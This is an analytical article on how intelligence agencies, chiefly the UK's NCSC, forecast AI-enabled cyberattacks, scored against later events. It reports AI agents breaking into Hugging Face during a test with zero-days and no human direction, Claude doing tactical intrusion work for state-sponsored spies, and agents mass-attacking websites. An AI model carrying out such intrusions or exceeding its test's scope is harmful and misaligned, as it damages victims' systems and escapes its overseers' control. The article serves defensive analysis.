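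Attackers are also becoming harder to tell apart. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each attack, which removes a traditional way of linking attacks to a known group. Anthropic adds that skill is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an operation, so an investigator who finds a polished intrusion can't safely conclude that a state or a large gang carried it out.

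### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin's account of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, and success is easy to recognise. An exploit works or it doesn't, and automated systems handle such clear signals well.
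2. Defence often has no clear sign of success, so an automated system can't easily tell whether it has done the right thing.
3. A failed attack may cost the attacker nothing. A mistaken defensive action can shut down the very systems it was meant to protect.
4. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which is slow.

The argument is strongest for criminals who attack many victims at once. The hacker who tried 1,200 websites failed at more than 90% of them and could ignore those failures. The argument is weaker for spies, because a failed attempt may warn the one ministry they want to enter, and they can't easily tell whether their concealment is working. Spies also have some of the problems that Chismon attributes to defenders, which may be one reason people still made the important decisions in the 2025 campaign.

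Some defensive actions are also safer to automate than others. Wrongly locking an account does much less harm than a faulty update that stops everyone from working, because unlocking the account takes a few minutes. The FBI recommends that companies automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, and have staff review these actions afterwards. The NCSC offers a framework for judging the risk that includes whether an action can be reversed. Chismon accepts that the risk varies, but he thinks autonomous defence isn't ready for organisations to rely on.

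### Whether faster fixes help defenders enough

AI also helps defenders find flaws to fix. The NCSC's annual report, which Martin describes, says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. A British government trial of AI on its own networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

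A fix protects only those who install it. If software makers publish 100 fixes a month that affect a company, and the company takes 30 days on average to install each one, it has about 100 known flaws unfixed at any time. If AI helps the makers publish 300 fixes a month and the company still takes 30 days to install each one, it will have about 300 unfixed. To get back to 100, it would have to cut the average delay to ten days. The flaws were there before anyone found them, but attackers can use a flaw much more easily once it is public.

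The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds that some old systems can't get updates because their makers no longer support them. Owners have to replace these systems or bring them back into support, which costs far more than installing a fix.

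If the supply of old flaws is limited, the surge should eventually leave software safer. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. How much damage comes first depends on how quickly organisations install fixes, but installing them too quickly can also cause disruption. Johnson notes that some of the November outages in the United States appear to have come partly from the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. A company that loses a day's business to an update may well test the next one for longer, which leaves it exposed to attack in the meantime.

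## How official forecasts of AI cyberattacks have fared

Several intelligence agencies, which see secret as well as public evidence about attackers, have published forecasts of how AI would change cyberattacks. The UK's NCSC provides the best test of their judgement because it has made dated forecasts since January 2024 and defines its probability terms numerically. It has mostly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would grow. Its forecasts of harm have been somewhat more accurate, though they are harder to score.

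### What "unlikely" means

British intelligence assessments use a fixed scale called the PHIA probability yardstick, after the government office that maintains it.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

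If the scale works as intended, events that the NCSC calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten, so it is weak evidence of bad judgement when one of them happens. The Brier score measures a miss by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

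### January 2024

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and that sophisticated uses were highly likely to be limited to attackers with expertise, resources and good training data. Nothing public contradicts the date, since the first well-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. But the date was fairly easy to forecast, because 2025 was only eleven months away when the NCSC wrote.

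The NCSC correctly forecast who would benefit, but for the wrong reason. A state-sponsored group did run that campaign, but it used a commercial coding agent and freely available tools, with no sign that it needed special training data. If attackers had needed such data, a shortage of it would also have kept out the lone activist and the undergraduates of 2026. The NCSC did allow a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would become less important as better models spread.

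The assessment also estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker with each stage of an attack. For moving through a network after the first break-in, it forecast "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for novices. The estimate for the skilled groups was too low, since Claude did most of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign, including trying stolen passwords deeper in the network. The estimate for novices has been more accurate, since almost nobody in RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots completed the harder attack chains.

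The NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the two years. HSToday reported that the NCSC's 2025 annual review showed a rise of about 50% in highly significant incidents and evidence that attackers were using AI to improve existing tactics. It is unknown how much of the rise came from AI. The NCSC had said that more numerous, complex and damaging operations would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI, but operations would also change in these ways if attackers had improved for other reasons.

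### May 2025

The forecast most directly about pace is in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027" and added, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with several zero-days and no human direction. The NCSC's forecast was wrong about capability, which grew faster than it predicted. The forecast covered the "development" of such attacks, and a test is enough to show that somebody has developed one. If the NCSC meant only attacks by criminals and spies, not accidents during a test, the forecast still stands, because people chose the victims in nearly all the known malicious cases, and the most automated ones relied on familiar flaws.

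The error was moderate. A 30% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the score for a 50% forecast but much better than the 0.90 for "remote chance", read as 5%. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which was good advice but can't be scored without knowing what would have counted as a surprise.

The assessment also underestimated how quickly AI would help people find zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. It expected AI to mainly help skilled attackers who could tune their own models or build national ones. By summer 2026, a group that included two undergraduates was finding zero-days with Claude.

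Several other judgements look right. The NCSC thought it almost certain that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 fits that forecast. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. It also expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks, but VulnCheck's figures for 2026 are mixed on this.

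### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected leading models to exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, adding: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

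The warning held up well on capability. The attack on Hugging Face began within three weeks, and AISI reported the takeovers of its hardened Zero Energy network within six months. But the agencies gave no probability and didn't say what would count as a transformation. ASD, the Australian agency that helped write the warning, introduces it in *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) with the narrower claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which almost any eventful half-year would confirm.

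The National Academies' 2026 consultation is even harder to test. It concluded that AI speeds up attack more readily than defence and that limits on access to models are unlikely to last. Both conclusions fit the events of the autumn, but neither gives a date, so their timing can't be checked. It is also hard for anyone to write a forecast that others can check because, as the consultation noted, there is no accepted way to track AI's cyber abilities.

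### Forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's third assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028, as does the annual review that the agency published on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two judgements from the review:

- It is highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028.
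- It is highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028.

The second may already be true. Anthropic's cases include Chinese state-sponsored attackers in 2025 and Russian-speaking spies in 2026, although a few cases don't show that the practice is routine. The forecast is more likely to be too slow than too fast.

The infrastructure forecast is still open, and its outcome may depend on what "AI-powered" means. Malware that calls a model while it runs is much rarer than malware written with a model's help, and investigators often can't tell when a model helped write it. Attacks on infrastructure also don't require AI. Britain and the EU blame Russia's FSB for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people.

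AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) also reports the judgement that AI is more likely to enhance and scale existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. A week earlier, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in a programming language behind 70% of websites. The judgement therefore looks doubtful as a forecast of what AI can find, but more reasonable as a forecast of what most attackers will bother to use.

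According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC had already judged in June 2026 that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028. Within five months, it was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks through familiar weaknesses. It is unclear whether enough of those attacks hit legacy systems to fulfil the forecast, but 2028 now seems a late date for it.

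### The judgement of 1 December

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies quotes its main judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of UK enterprise networks. The networks most at risk are those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable.

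The judgement is vaguer than the agency's formal assessments. "Possible" isn't a term on the yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%. If it means only that some networks would be breached, the NCSC is too cautious. The hacker whose agents tried 1,200 websites that autumn succeeded at about 8% of them. Websites are easier to breach than whole networks, but some enterprise networks are surely weak enough to be breached too. A useful estimate would need a number, which researchers could get by testing a random sample of networks with their owners' permission.

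According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also warned against treating the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The warning is fair because Zero Energy had no security team to respond, but it rules out only a very strong claim. A model could fail against half of all hardened organisations and still be extremely dangerous.

According to the post, any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, which would include the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025.

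### Capability forecasts and harm forecasts

| Date | Kind | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Capability | Minimal help for skilled attackers inside networks, over two years | Claude did much of this work in 2025 | Too slow |
| January 2024 | Harm | More numerous and damaging attacks almost certain, over two years | Serious incidents rose, but AI's share is unknown | Unclear |
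| May 2025 | Capability | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Happened during a test in July 2026 | Too slow |
| May 2025 | Harm | More attacks on unpatched systems almost certain by 2027 | AI-assisted attacks rose from September 2026 | Roughly right |
| June 2026 | Capability | Transformation within months | Large jumps within six months | Roughly right |
| June 2026 | Harm | Attacks on legacy flaws at scale likely by 2028 | Apparently under way | Probably too slow |
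| November 2026 | Harm | Ransomware attack on infrastructure with AI-powered malware highly likely by 2028 | Open | None yet |

Forecasts of capability from outside the intelligence agencies also underestimated how quickly it would grow. AISI's November 2025 doubling time implied that models would not reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks until around the end of 2028, about two and a half years after Mythos Preview solved AISI's tasks of that length. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast for software tasks is easier to assess because it included probabilities. The best model has since reached roughly her 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five, so her forecast was less wrong than the gap between 24 and 40 hours suggests.

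These misses aren't independent. Models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which alone would make every forecast based on the earlier trend too slow. Several errors in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than if each had a separate cause.

It is less clear that forecasts of harm were early, and if they were, it was by months. In April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described the number of incidents as "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. The Five Eyes warning followed in June, and the NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Martin reports that on 3 November Horne spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise but gave no figures to show whether it was unprecedented.

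Incident counts are a poor basis for concluding that the NCSC overestimated harm. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 204 nationally significant incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review, while Constantin gives 80 for the year to August 2026. Horne called the numbers steady, but at the earlier rate the count would have passed 80 in less than five months, well before he spoke. He may have been talking about a different total, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, so the two figures don't reliably show that attacks fell by 61%. The count of 80 also excludes the autumn rise, which came just after that year ended.

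The recent figures do support the NCSC's view of how attackers get in. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or attacking a remote service.

### Why agencies might err

Classified intelligence probably helps more with forecasts of harm than with forecasts of capability. The NCSC draws on such intelligence, and Tech Monitor quotes a minister who described the May 2025 report as a declassified intelligence assessment. Intercepted messages could reveal careful attackers who are missing from the public record, but they are less likely to reveal how good an American company's next model will be, which the NCSC most needed to know in 2025. Clearing classified material for publication can also take time. If an assessment spends four months in drafting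 and clearance while time horizons double every 4.7 months, models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long by the time it is published.

Agencies also have reasons to exaggerate harm. The public is more likely to blame them for failing to foresee an attack than for warning of one that never happens, and warnings help justify requests for money. The November review announced £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The warnings may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to give more weight to the ones that outsiders can check.

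A warning can also seem wrong because people heeded it. If Horne's speech persuades enough companies to install security fixes, fewer attacks will succeed and his forecast will seem too pessimistic.

Caution about predicting anything new lowers forecasts of capability. In January 2024 the NCSC explicitly assumed there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, and in May 2025 it expected attackers to keep doing familiar things more efficiently. Such forecasts are right in most years but miss sudden jumps in ability. The NCSC's role as an adviser may reinforce this caution. It mostly tells organisations to install updates, protect accounts and keep backups, so it has good reason to stress that most attacks still exploit old weaknesses. That has been true so far, but it is weak evidence of how soon a model will be able to do more.
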